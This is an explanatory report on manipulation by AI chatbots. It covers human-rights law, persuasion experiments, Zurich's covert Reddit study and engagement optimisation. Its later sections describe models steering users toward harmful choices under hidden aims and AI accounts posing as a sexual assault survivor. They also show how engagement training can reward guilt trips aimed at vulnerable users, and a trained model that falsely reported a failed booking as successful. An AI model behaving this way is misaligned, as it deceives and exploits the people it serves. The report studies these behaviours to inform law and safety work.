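# Manipulation of decisions and emotions by AI systems: human rights, soft law and remedies

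## What manipulation is and which human rights it touches

Manipulation by AI systems is influence on what people decide or feel that bypasses or exploits their judgement instead of engaging it. The systems concerned include recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, and chatbots, with which people discuss purchases, politics, their health and their private lives. Governments and international bodies treat such influence partly as a matter of human dignity and human rights. Many of the texts that take this approach are soft law, meaning standards that states or companies endorse but that no court can enforce as such. Someone harmed through a chatbot also needs a remedy, which means both a procedure in which an authority hears the complaint and a result, such as compensation, an order to stop, a correction or a guarantee against repetition.

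A customer opens a gym's chat window to cancel her membership. If the chatbot correctly points out that at two visits a week she pays less than she would for single tickets, this is persuasion, because she can see the reason and weigh it. If "pause for a month" is already ticked on the screen, the operator is nudging her, which means arranging how a choice is presented while leaving every option open. A false warning that the joining fee doubles tomorrow is deception. It is manipulation if the software has inferred from her earlier messages that she is ashamed of giving things up, and the chatbot brings up the goals she set herself in January. Every word is true and she can still cancel, but the system has chosen the topic because it exploits her shame, and she doesn't know this. If the operator refuses to let her cancel unless she pays a year's fees on the spot, this is coercion, because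 it leaves her only one option she can accept.

Manipulation overlaps with both deception and nudging. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, count deception as one kind of manipulation, since planting a false belief is a way to influence someone covertly. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, agree, and add that true statements can also manipulate, as when someone discourages a person from flying by talking about real recent crashes. Some nudges may be manipulative too. A nutrition label slows people down and informs them, and Susser and colleagues do not consider it manipulative. They consider it plausibly manipulative for a cafeteria to put healthy food at eye level, because this relies on a bias that diners do not notice, but they accept that the good it does may justify it. That possibility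 makes an absolute right against manipulation harder to defend.

### Hidden influence, and four criteria for AI systems

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. Susser and colleagues list three proposals, drawn from the philosopher Robert Noggle: influence that bypasses a person's rational deliberation, as subliminal messages do; pressure that stops short of coercion, as in some blackmail; and trickery, the method of Iago in *Othello*. Their own account is closest to trickery. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting a vulnerability in how that person decides. "Covertly" means that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the choice. An open guilt trip therefore counts only as a failed attempt at manipulation. They require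 covertness because people who know about an influence can take it into account like any other and still make their own decision, a chance that hidden influence removes.

Digital technology suits this kind of influence because constant data collection reveals an individual's weaknesses, and an interface can adapt to them in real time. Susser and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents, which an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017, on the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, defeated or useless. Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements.

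Susser and colleagues hold that such techniques reduce people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply in the same journal, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that online technology influences its users, that this influence is manipulative, and that it thereby reduces their autonomy. On this view, researchers have to test for the loss of autonomy by experiment and cannot establish it by definition.

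Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and ask how to measure each one in an AI system, rather than proposing another definition.

An AI system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, the system has an incentive to control a quantity X when there is a path of the form action → X → reward. For example, if a recommender maximises the sum of its rewards over time, the posts it shows today change the user's state tomorrow, which affects how easily it earns its next reward. The path therefore runs through the user's mind. Longer horizons leave more room for this kind of influence, since addiction takes more than one step to develop. A system with such an incentive may still never act on it if the system is weak or badly trained.

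Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking users directly is a poor test because they may be mistaken about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt a yes. Carroll and colleagues also use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They classify influence that people know about as persuasion if people assent to it and as coercion if they do not. This account of coercion is hard to reconcile with the definition they cite elsewhere, which requires the coercer to leave the target only one acceptable choice. The gym customer who notices the appeal to her shame, resents it and cancels anyway would count as coerced under the first account, even though she has lost no options.

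Harm is the most political criterion for manipulation, though it seems the obvious one. Saying that a system harmed someone means that they would have been better off without it, which requires a baseline for comparison. For a recommender, the baseline might be a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer. People's preferences also change without software's influence, sometimes towards views that others deplore. And many people consider some influence that exploits inertia beneficial, such as making organ donation the default.

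### Manipulation that nobody intended

Suppose a gym tells its developers only to reduce cancellations, and they train its chatbot by rewarding conversations after which the customer keeps their membership. Over many conversations, the chatbot learns to appeal to shame because such appeals prevent cancellations, even though no engineer wrote the tactic and no manager asked for it.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, and online manipulation as someone's use of technology to influence someone else. By that definition, nobody in this story manipulated the victim, unless the operator's general wish to keep its members counts as the intention. Carroll and colleagues start from this kind of case and describe two ways it can arise. A language model trained on text from the internet can reproduce the manipulation in that text, for instance in novels. Or developers may optimise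 a system for human feedback (clicks, watch time, approval), and manipulation turns out to be an effective way of getting it.

Carroll and colleagues propose looking for intent in the system's behaviour. They say a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about a mind or moral status and takes no responsibility away from designers. The purpose is to distinguish a systematic pattern from a chance remark. One test they suggest is to intervene and see whether the system changes its tactics in whatever way preserves its influence over the user. If it does, the behaviour looks planned. Another test counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system had alternatives and the chosen action was at least as good as any of them, judged by the system's own model of the world and its own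 goals. This test is difficult to run on language models because their model of the world is implicit and hard to get at. But a definition without intent would catch a system that behaved badly once, by accident, while trying out actions at random. They leave the question open.

The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom they cite, takes a position in between, requiring only that a manipulator intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how. That fits the gym rather well. A company that rewards retention but never looks at how its chatbot secures it has an aim and is reckless about the means.

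Later papers differ on the definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts the thin, behavioural notion of intent and warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, which is a good proxy on average but backfires in some cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering of a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition explicitly includes emotions and does not require human intent, but it does require the objective to be hidden as well as the steering. Read literally, it would not cover the gym's customer, who knows that the gym wants her to stay but cannot see the tactic.

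These differences can affect how courts decide cases. Carroll and colleagues note that, in financial markets, US law treats manipulation as an offence only if it is intentional, while UK law does not require intent. Most US rules on deceptive trading do not require intent either, but courts still treat it as key evidence, and there is little precedent on what intent means when an algorithm produced the tactic.

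### The rights in the treaties

The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. Article 18 gives everyone the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, for reasons such as public safety, but the article does not let them restrict thought itself, and Article 4 forbids them to suspend Article 18 even in a public emergency. Lawyers therefore call freedom of thought absolute. Article 19 similarly gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and permits restrictions only on expression.

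Article 17 of the Covenant also prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and entitles people to legal protection against it. This bears on manipulation because a system usually needs personal data to find a person's vulnerabilities. Article 24 gives every child the right to be protected by family, society and the state as their status as a minor requires. Article 2(3) obliges each state to ensure that anyone whose rights are violated has an effective remedy, that a competent authority decides the claim, and that the authorities enforce any remedy granted.

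The Covenant does not mention mental integrity, but *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* finds protection for it in Article 17 of the Covenant, Article 3 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The paper argues that the right covers more than direct interventions in the brain. Threats against a person or harassment of close relatives can infringe it, and the European Court of Human Rights has found harm to psychological integrity in a case about defamatory statements and sexual photographs in the media. Words alone can therefore infringe the right, but victims notice these hostile acts and may not notice manipulation by a friendly chatbot. *Law, neuroscience, and authenticity by design* found no significant European human-rights cases that explicitly penalize external psychological manipulation.

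### What freedom of thought protects

Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, made the first attempt in the UN system to set out the content of this right comprehensively. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies, and lawyers usually cite the report by its document number, A/76/380. It proposes four elements:

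- freedom not to reveal one's thoughts;
- freedom from punishment for them, whether the authorities have read them correctly or only guessed;
- freedom from impermissible alteration of them;
- an environment, for which the state has some responsibility, that makes free thought possible.

The bar on impermissible alteration of thought is the protection that applies most directly to AI systems. Shaheed divides such alteration into three kinds: coercion, which uses force or threats; modification, which directly changes brain chemistry or function without informed consent; and manipulation, which engages and controls psychological processes. Parents, advertisers and governments constantly alter people's thoughts, so the scope of the bar depends on what counts as "impermissible". For manipulation, Shaheed suggests judging each case by four factors: whether the person gave free and informed consent,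 whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the intended influence, whether a stronger party exploited an imbalance of power, and whether there was harm. Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary or only an aggravating factor, and Shaheed notes that influence which undermines rational decision-making may impair freedom of thought even when it serves a good end.

The gym customer's case meets most of the criteria on this list. She agreed to chat about her membership, but not to have her insecurities catalogued. A reasonable person would not have guessed the tactic, and the operator holds a file on her while she has nothing comparable on it. But the harm to her is a monthly fee, and most people would hesitate to call that a violation of the article that also protects dissidents from re-education camps.

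The weight of each factor also depends on who is involved. Shaheed would give more weight to the imbalance of power where digital filtering shapes what children think, and would ask for proof of harm where the influence comes from a parent. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child went further, urging states to identify and ban digital practices that manipulate or interfere with children's thinking, including automated systems that can sway how children act or feel.

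For adults, it is unsettled whether freedom of thought covers emotions, because international law does not define "thought". The legal scholar Nita Farahany, whom Shaheed consulted, limits the word to products of cognition with substantive content and excludes emotions, inclinations and preferences. Others reply that emotions are part of thinking because they dispose a person towards one conclusion over another. If Farahany is right, Article 18 may not cover a chatbot that makes its user lonelier or more attached without changing any belief. A claim would then have to rest on mental integrity or privacy.

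### Can an absolute right cover everyday influence?

Supporters of treating manipulation as a human rights issue argue that the right to freedom of thought has been neglected and that its content needs updating. More than 100 national constitutions recognise the right, according to Shaheed, but courts hardly ever apply it. Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar who made a submission to Shaheed's inquiry, described it as "the only human right without any real application". Susie Alegre and Aaron Shull, in their own *Freedom of Thought*, rank it with the prohibitions on torture and slavery and divide it into three parts, namely mental privacy, freedom from manipulation and freedom from penalties for thoughts alone. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) argues that techniques such as microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to personal data, threaten people's right to construct their own identity.

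*The Autonomous Mind* makes the bolder claim that the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated is already settled law in many countries. The American cases it relies on do not support so broad a claim. In *Stanley v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court held that a state could not forbid a man to keep obscene films in private, because that would amount to controlling the moral content of his thoughts. In *Rennie v. Klein*, the court referred to protecting mental processes from governmental interference. Both cases concerned interference by the government, and neither court had to decide what a company may do to its customers.

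Critics doubt that the right to freedom of thought can be absolute and also cover manipulation. *Enslaving Minds* argues that an absolute right allows no justified interference. Manipulation, on the usual view, is wrong only other things being equal, so it can sometimes be justified, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level. An absolute right therefore cannot be a right against manipulation as such. The article adds that it is unclear which influences count as manipulation, and that coercion and direct brain modification violate freedom of thought without being manipulative. It focuses instead on whether an intervention undermines or bypasses mental autonomy. *Freedom of thought is under threat*, an article in The Conversation, raises the practical concern that an absolute right could override other important concerns.

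Alegre and Shull anticipate part of this when they write that the right is absolute but that not every influence on thinking violates it. The Covenant's drafters took the same view of coercion, which they thought did not include moral or intellectual persuasion. This answer works, but if consent, concealment, power and harm help to decide whether an alteration is "impermissible", then defining a violation requires the weighing that an absolute right was supposed to exclude. The absolute protection then covers much less, and probably not the gym's customer. Someone whom a system has isolated and influenced for months has a far better claim.

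The other objection is that treaties bind states, not the firms that build chatbots. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant, publishes its interpretations of the text as general comments. Its *General Comment No. 31* (2004) says that the Covenant's obligations have no direct effect between private parties under international law. But it also says that states must *ensure* the rights as well as respect them, and the whole rights framing depends on this. A state fully meets this duty only if it also protects people against private persons and companies whose acts would impair those rights, in so far as the rights can apply between private parties. A state that fails to take appropriate measures, or to use due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress such harm, may itself violate the Covenant.

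Under this duty to protect, a user with a grievance about a chatbot can complain that the state lacks a necessary law or that its regulator failed to act, but she has no claim against the company. For that she needs national legislation, and the Committee warns that the Covenant is no substitute for domestic criminal or civil law. The Committee requires remedies to be accessible and adapted to vulnerable people, particularly children. A remedy must end any continuing violation and include reparation, which generally means compensation and, where appropriate, restitution, rehabilitation, a public apology or guarantees of non-repetition.

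### Soft law and five questions

Shaheed's report and the Committee's general comments are soft law, although they interpret a binding treaty. So are the guidelines and recommendations on AI that governments have adopted in recent years. Shaheed, for example, cites the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in asking technology companies to examine whether their products might violate freedom of thought, but ignoring that request breaks no law. Such texts can still take effect indirectly, when a legislature copies a principle into a statute or a company writes it into its own terms. Until that happens, there is an enforcement gap, meaning that a harmed person has no procedure for getting the principle applied.

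Five questions measure that distance, for a guideline as well as for a statute. The Covenant's own answers show how they work.

1. Who can complain? Individuals whose rights a state has violated, or someone acting on their behalf.
2. To whom? To the national courts or authorities that Article 2(3) requires and then, if the state has accepted the Covenant's Optional Protocol, to the Human Rights Committee.
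3. What must the complainant prove? That an influence crossed the line into impermissible alteration of thought, or infringed another Covenant right, and that the state failed in its duty to protect against it.
4. What can the body that hears the complaint order? National authorities can grant whatever domestic law provides. The Committee issues "Views", in which it can call for reparation and for changes in law or practice, but it has no means of enforcing them.
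5. What have complainants obtained so far? On freedom of thought, next to nothing: when Shaheed reported in 2021 the Committee had, with one possible exception, never considered the right itself, and had decided such cases under other articles.

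## Experiments on how far AI systems can change people's decisions

Someone who complains that a chatbot changed her decision has to say what she would have decided without it, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate this for groups by randomly assigning people to a conversation with a persuasive AI system or to a comparison activity, then comparing the groups' average results. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ, apart from chance, only in which activity they were given.

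Suppose eight people rate their agreement with the statement "rail fares should be frozen" from 0 to 100. Four of them first talk to a chatbot that argues for the freeze, and their ratings afterwards are 40, 55, 70 and 75, an average of 60. The other four chat about something unrelated and give 35, 50, 60 and 63, an average of 52. The effect is 60 − 52 = 8 points, which researchers call percentage points. One person may have moved by 32 points and the other three not at all, so the result doesn't mean that 8% of people changed their minds. With only four people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of this size, so the experiments below use hundreds or thousands of people.

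### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 political issues. On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The main aim was to find out which of four factors increase this effect: the model's size, its post-training (the training that developers add once a model has learned to predict text), the instructions in its prompt, and personal data about the user.

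| Change to the system | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.59 |
| A newer version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with different post-training | 3.50 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method on commercial models | 0.63 |
| Extra training on conversations that had worked (open models) | 0.26 (could be chance) |
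| A prompt to give facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the user | 0.43 |

The figure for model size is less certain than it looks, because larger models were not reliably more persuasive among the commercial models alone, which each company trains in its own way. The method of picking among draft replies is more worrying, because it made an open model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big companies would therefore not stop someone who wanted to build a persuasive chatbot.

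Talking to a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message that the same model had written. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found that messages written by a model can change views too. In three experiments with 4,829 people, the messages shifted views on policies such as a carbon tax.

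The successful set-ups all produced a lot of information. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could look up was associated with a gain of 0.3 points, while storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values were less persuasive than plain facts. Across all conversations, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but when the prompt asked the newer GPT-4o for facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system tuned for maximum persuasion would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

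The false claims seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims, not the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

### Personal data, debates and elections

Personalisation, the technique closest to what Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum mean by manipulation, which targets an individual's weaknesses, added less than half a point. But it used data such as age, party and earlier opinions, which don't show whether someone is, for example, ashamed of giving things up. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much a chatbot that had learned of such a weakness could influence her.

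Personal data seemed to matter more in an earlier experiment. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people moved towards their opponent's view were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no such information. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without the information, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

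The article does not clearly show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. It originally reported a significant gap between GPT-4 with and without the data, but an *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated gap is still large, at 48.7%, but its margin of error runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, which includes zero. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also did not find tailored messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the much larger British experiments.

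Opinions on policy may be easier to shift than a choice between candidates in a live campaign. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could change candidate preferences before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The chatbots shifted preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about the candidates' personalities. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2025), the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

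### Newer models against expert persuaders

An effect of nine points is hard to judge without knowing how large an effect a skilled human can achieve. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared expert humans with newer AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated a policy statement, chatted by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, then rated the statement again.

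The AI systems beat ordinary crowd workers by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The 56 elite debaters came closest to the AI systems, losing by 4.6 points. They included four world champions, had picked the topics themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place did not close the gap.

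The AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished once the researchers held it to human length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in under a second. With the restrictions, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, human and AI, that number closely predicted persuasive effect.

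The AI's advantage also held when real money was involved. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of this counts as persuasion, because the chatbot gives reasons and the user can weigh them and answer back. But users were bad at spotting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims left them feeling as well informed as true ones. A person who gets 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them. If the operator knows that many of them are false and lets the system continue, the result is hard to distinguish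 from deception.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

To study manipulation, researchers have to give the system an aim that works against the user or that the user doesn't know about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) did both in a trial with 233 people, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Each participant played someone with a given problem, such as buying a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work, and rated four possible solutions. One solution was good for that person and the other three were harmful. Among the products, for example, one probably didn't exist, one was over budget and one had a low entry price but a hidden subscription. After at least ten exchanges with an assistant, participants rated the options again.

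All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral assistant tried to help the user. The manipulative assistant secretly received 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good option. The third assistant had the same aim as the manipulative one, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

In the shopping scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of cases with the neutral assistant, 61.4% with the manipulative one and 59.6% with the one that had the list. (The abstract gives slightly different figures for the first two.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. These rates are shares of decisions, so they can't be compared with the nine points in the political experiments, which were measured on an opinion scale. Most people still called the manipulative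 assistants helpful. In the shopping scenarios, 13% of people with the plain manipulative assistant and 29% of those with the one that had the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% did.

The assistant with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 46% of its replies linked the harmful option with good feelings, and 5% used guilt.

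Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to sway people and that special tactics add little. Their design doesn't quite support this, because the manipulative assistant without those tactics still had the user's personality scores and instructions to consider the associated weaknesses. Participants also weren't spending their own money or facing the problem themselves, and people may defer more readily to an assistant about an invented budget than about their own. The trial does show that an assistant can steer people against their stated interests without most of them noticing, which none of the political experiments set out to test.

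Google DeepMind ran a much larger study on its own model, Gemini 3 Pro (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, 2026). The researchers recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and asked them about a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. The model's covert goal was to move the person towards one side. In one version, the model was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive. A comparison group turned over cards with equally one-sided arguments.

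The study measured how often the model used manipulative techniques separately from how often people changed their minds. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained at least one such technique when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8% when it was not. The table gives the share of people initially opposed to the promoted side who switched to it, calculated from the study's published results.

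| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a covert goal only | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Comparing the cards with either chatbot shows what a conversation adds to biased reading material. Only a comparison of the last two columns isolates the effect of the manipulative techniques. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance for funds and policies, but not for supplements. In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, while blaming other groups and sowing doubt about other sources were associated with more. These are only correlations, since the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting.

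The counts of techniques are also uncertain. Another language model counted them, and it matched expert judgement on clear examples but matched human judgement on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

People's behaviour changed less than their beliefs. In the fund experiment, 62% of those whose chatbot was instructed to manipulate them put a bonus of about a pound or a dollar into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of the card group. Any effects on donations to a political cause or purchases of a supplement trial were too small to distinguish from zero. Neither fund was a bad choice, so switching harmed no one, and research ethics make it hard to test whether AI can push people into harmful choices.

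The fund experiment also shows that even a strong average effect is weak evidence that the chatbot changed a particular person's decision. When the chatbot had the manipulative prompt, 65% of participants switched, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. If everyone who would have switched after reading the cards would also have switched after using the chatbot, then 35 of every 65 people who switched with the chatbot would have switched anyway. A given person in that group is therefore slightly more likely than not to have switched without the chatbot.

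### Would the effects survive outside a survey?

Sceptics have good reasons to discount all these figures. The participants were paid volunteers who had set aside the time. In the election experiments they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and according to Nature Asia the effects may not carry over to a real campaign. Outside a study, few people discuss rail fares with a chatbot for 14 minutes, and those who do also hear from friends, newspapers and people with opposing views. None of the experiments described so far had two chatbots compete to persuade the same person.

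People may also be more guarded when they suspect an agenda. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation and was less persuasive when people had reason to think it politically biased. A plain label saying AI wrote a message has not been found to make such a difference.

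The effects faded over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

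Still, 1.9 points is a large effect to remain after a single conversation, and it is hard to attribute to politeness towards the researchers. Participants' attention was also less forced than it seems, since people in the 2025 experiments could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so even a small effect can reach many of them, and newer models outperform skilled professionals at persuasion.

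The most important open question here is whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate, and one-off experiments can't answer it. These experiments also used chatbots that had no history with the user. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings they did not test, and in those settings a system has months to learn what influences a person.

Two equally persuasive chatbots arguing opposing sides might cancel out each other's effects. But the companies that supply both would then have the advantage, since they can decide which positions their models argue for.

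### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers can avoid the artificial setting by testing persuasion on people who don't know they are in an experiment. A team at the University of Zurich did this on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to commenters who have shifted their view, which gives researchers a way to measure persuasion. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months.

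The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the model received only the post. For personalised replies, another model first estimated the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leanings from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies matched the forum's style. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

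This check let through many false claims. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* revealed in April 2025 that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the model also stated that the users had given informed consent and agreed to donate their data, though nobody had asked them.

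A draft of the results reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI wrote them. The second finding is probably more reliable. All three randomly assigned groups received AI comments, so the comparison with humans was not randomised. Human commenters choose which posts to answer and often write only a quick line. Deltas, which users award to comments that change their view, came from people who had joined the forum hoping to be challenged, so they are weak evidence about other people. The AI's false claims about personal experience make the result even harder to interpret, because an argument about sexual violence carries a different weight when it seems to come from a survivor. The draft was never formally published, so outsiders could not examine the analysis properly.

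The method was manipulative on nearly any definition, whatever the size of its effect. The users did not know that a machine was addressing them, that it might have a profile of them or that its life story was invented. Shaheed proposed four factors for judging whether an influence on thought is permissible. Three count against this method, since the users had not consented, were unaware of the influence and were plainly in a weaker position. The fourth, harm, is open to dispute. The political experiments avoided this problem because the tens of thousands of people who were given similar arguments had agreed to take part.

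The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told their members and complained to the university. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, and a spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* that the Reddit work was one of four studies in the project, which was about reducing political polarisation (Ho, 2025). The committee had warned that this study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but the university said the committee's decisions were not legally binding (404 Media, *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

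The university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish. These steps were all directed at the researchers and offered nothing to the users who had argued in good faith with an invented trauma counsellor. Unlike the moderators and the company, those users had no one to complain to.

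## Systems designed to keep users engaged, and their emotional effects

In the persuasion experiments, researchers wrote the chatbots' aims into their instructions. A commercial chatbot can instead learn manipulative behaviour from what its developer rewards, as the imagined gym's chatbot did. Engagement optimisation means training or designing a system to increase the time people spend on it, the messages they send, their return visits or the ratings they give. It raises particular concerns for companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or character with whom the user has a continuing relationship.

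### How a guilt trip can win without anyone choosing it

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training procedure. The developer prompts the model, scores its replies, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose a company trains a companion app's model to maximize the number of minutes a conversation continues after each reply. When a user types "good night", most replies wish the user good night too, but a few happen to ask why the user is leaving so soon. If people stay longer after those replies, the next version of the model will produce more of them, and some will sound needier than before.

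The quantity that this training increases is the average reward over all users. With two kinds of user, it is

J = s × S(a) + (1 − s) × N(b)

where s is the share of users who are susceptible to guilt, S(a) is the average reward from a susceptible user who gets reply a, and N(b) is the average reward from any other user, who gets reply b.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, so s = 0.02. After a plain goodbye, everyone stays for one more minute. After a guilt trip, the 20 susceptible users stay for 30 minutes, and the other 980 are annoyed and close the app at once.

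| Who gets the guilt trip | Calculation | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 1 | 1.00 |
| Everybody | 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 0 | 0.60 |
| Only susceptible users | 0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 1 | 1.58 |

Using guilt on everybody would raise J only if more than one user in 30 were susceptible. Using it only on susceptible users raises J however few of them there are, provided the system can detect some sign of who they are, even a quite unreliable one. If the system also annoyed 500 of the other users by mistake, the average would still be 1.08 minutes. J does not include the sleep that the 20 susceptible users lose.

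*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind from Chai Research, which runs a companion app. The researchers trained a second model to predict engagement from users' past behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring draft replies. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. People may have stayed because the conversations were better, but neither measure can distinguish better conversations from needier ones.

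### Models that single out vulnerable users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces such targeting. They used other language models to play the users so that no real people were put at risk. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. The simulated users rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained it on those ratings, repeating the process until the ratings stopped improving.

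In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and rewarded it for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them. In another, the model had to book a trip with a tool that failed, but users couldn't see the failure. It learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

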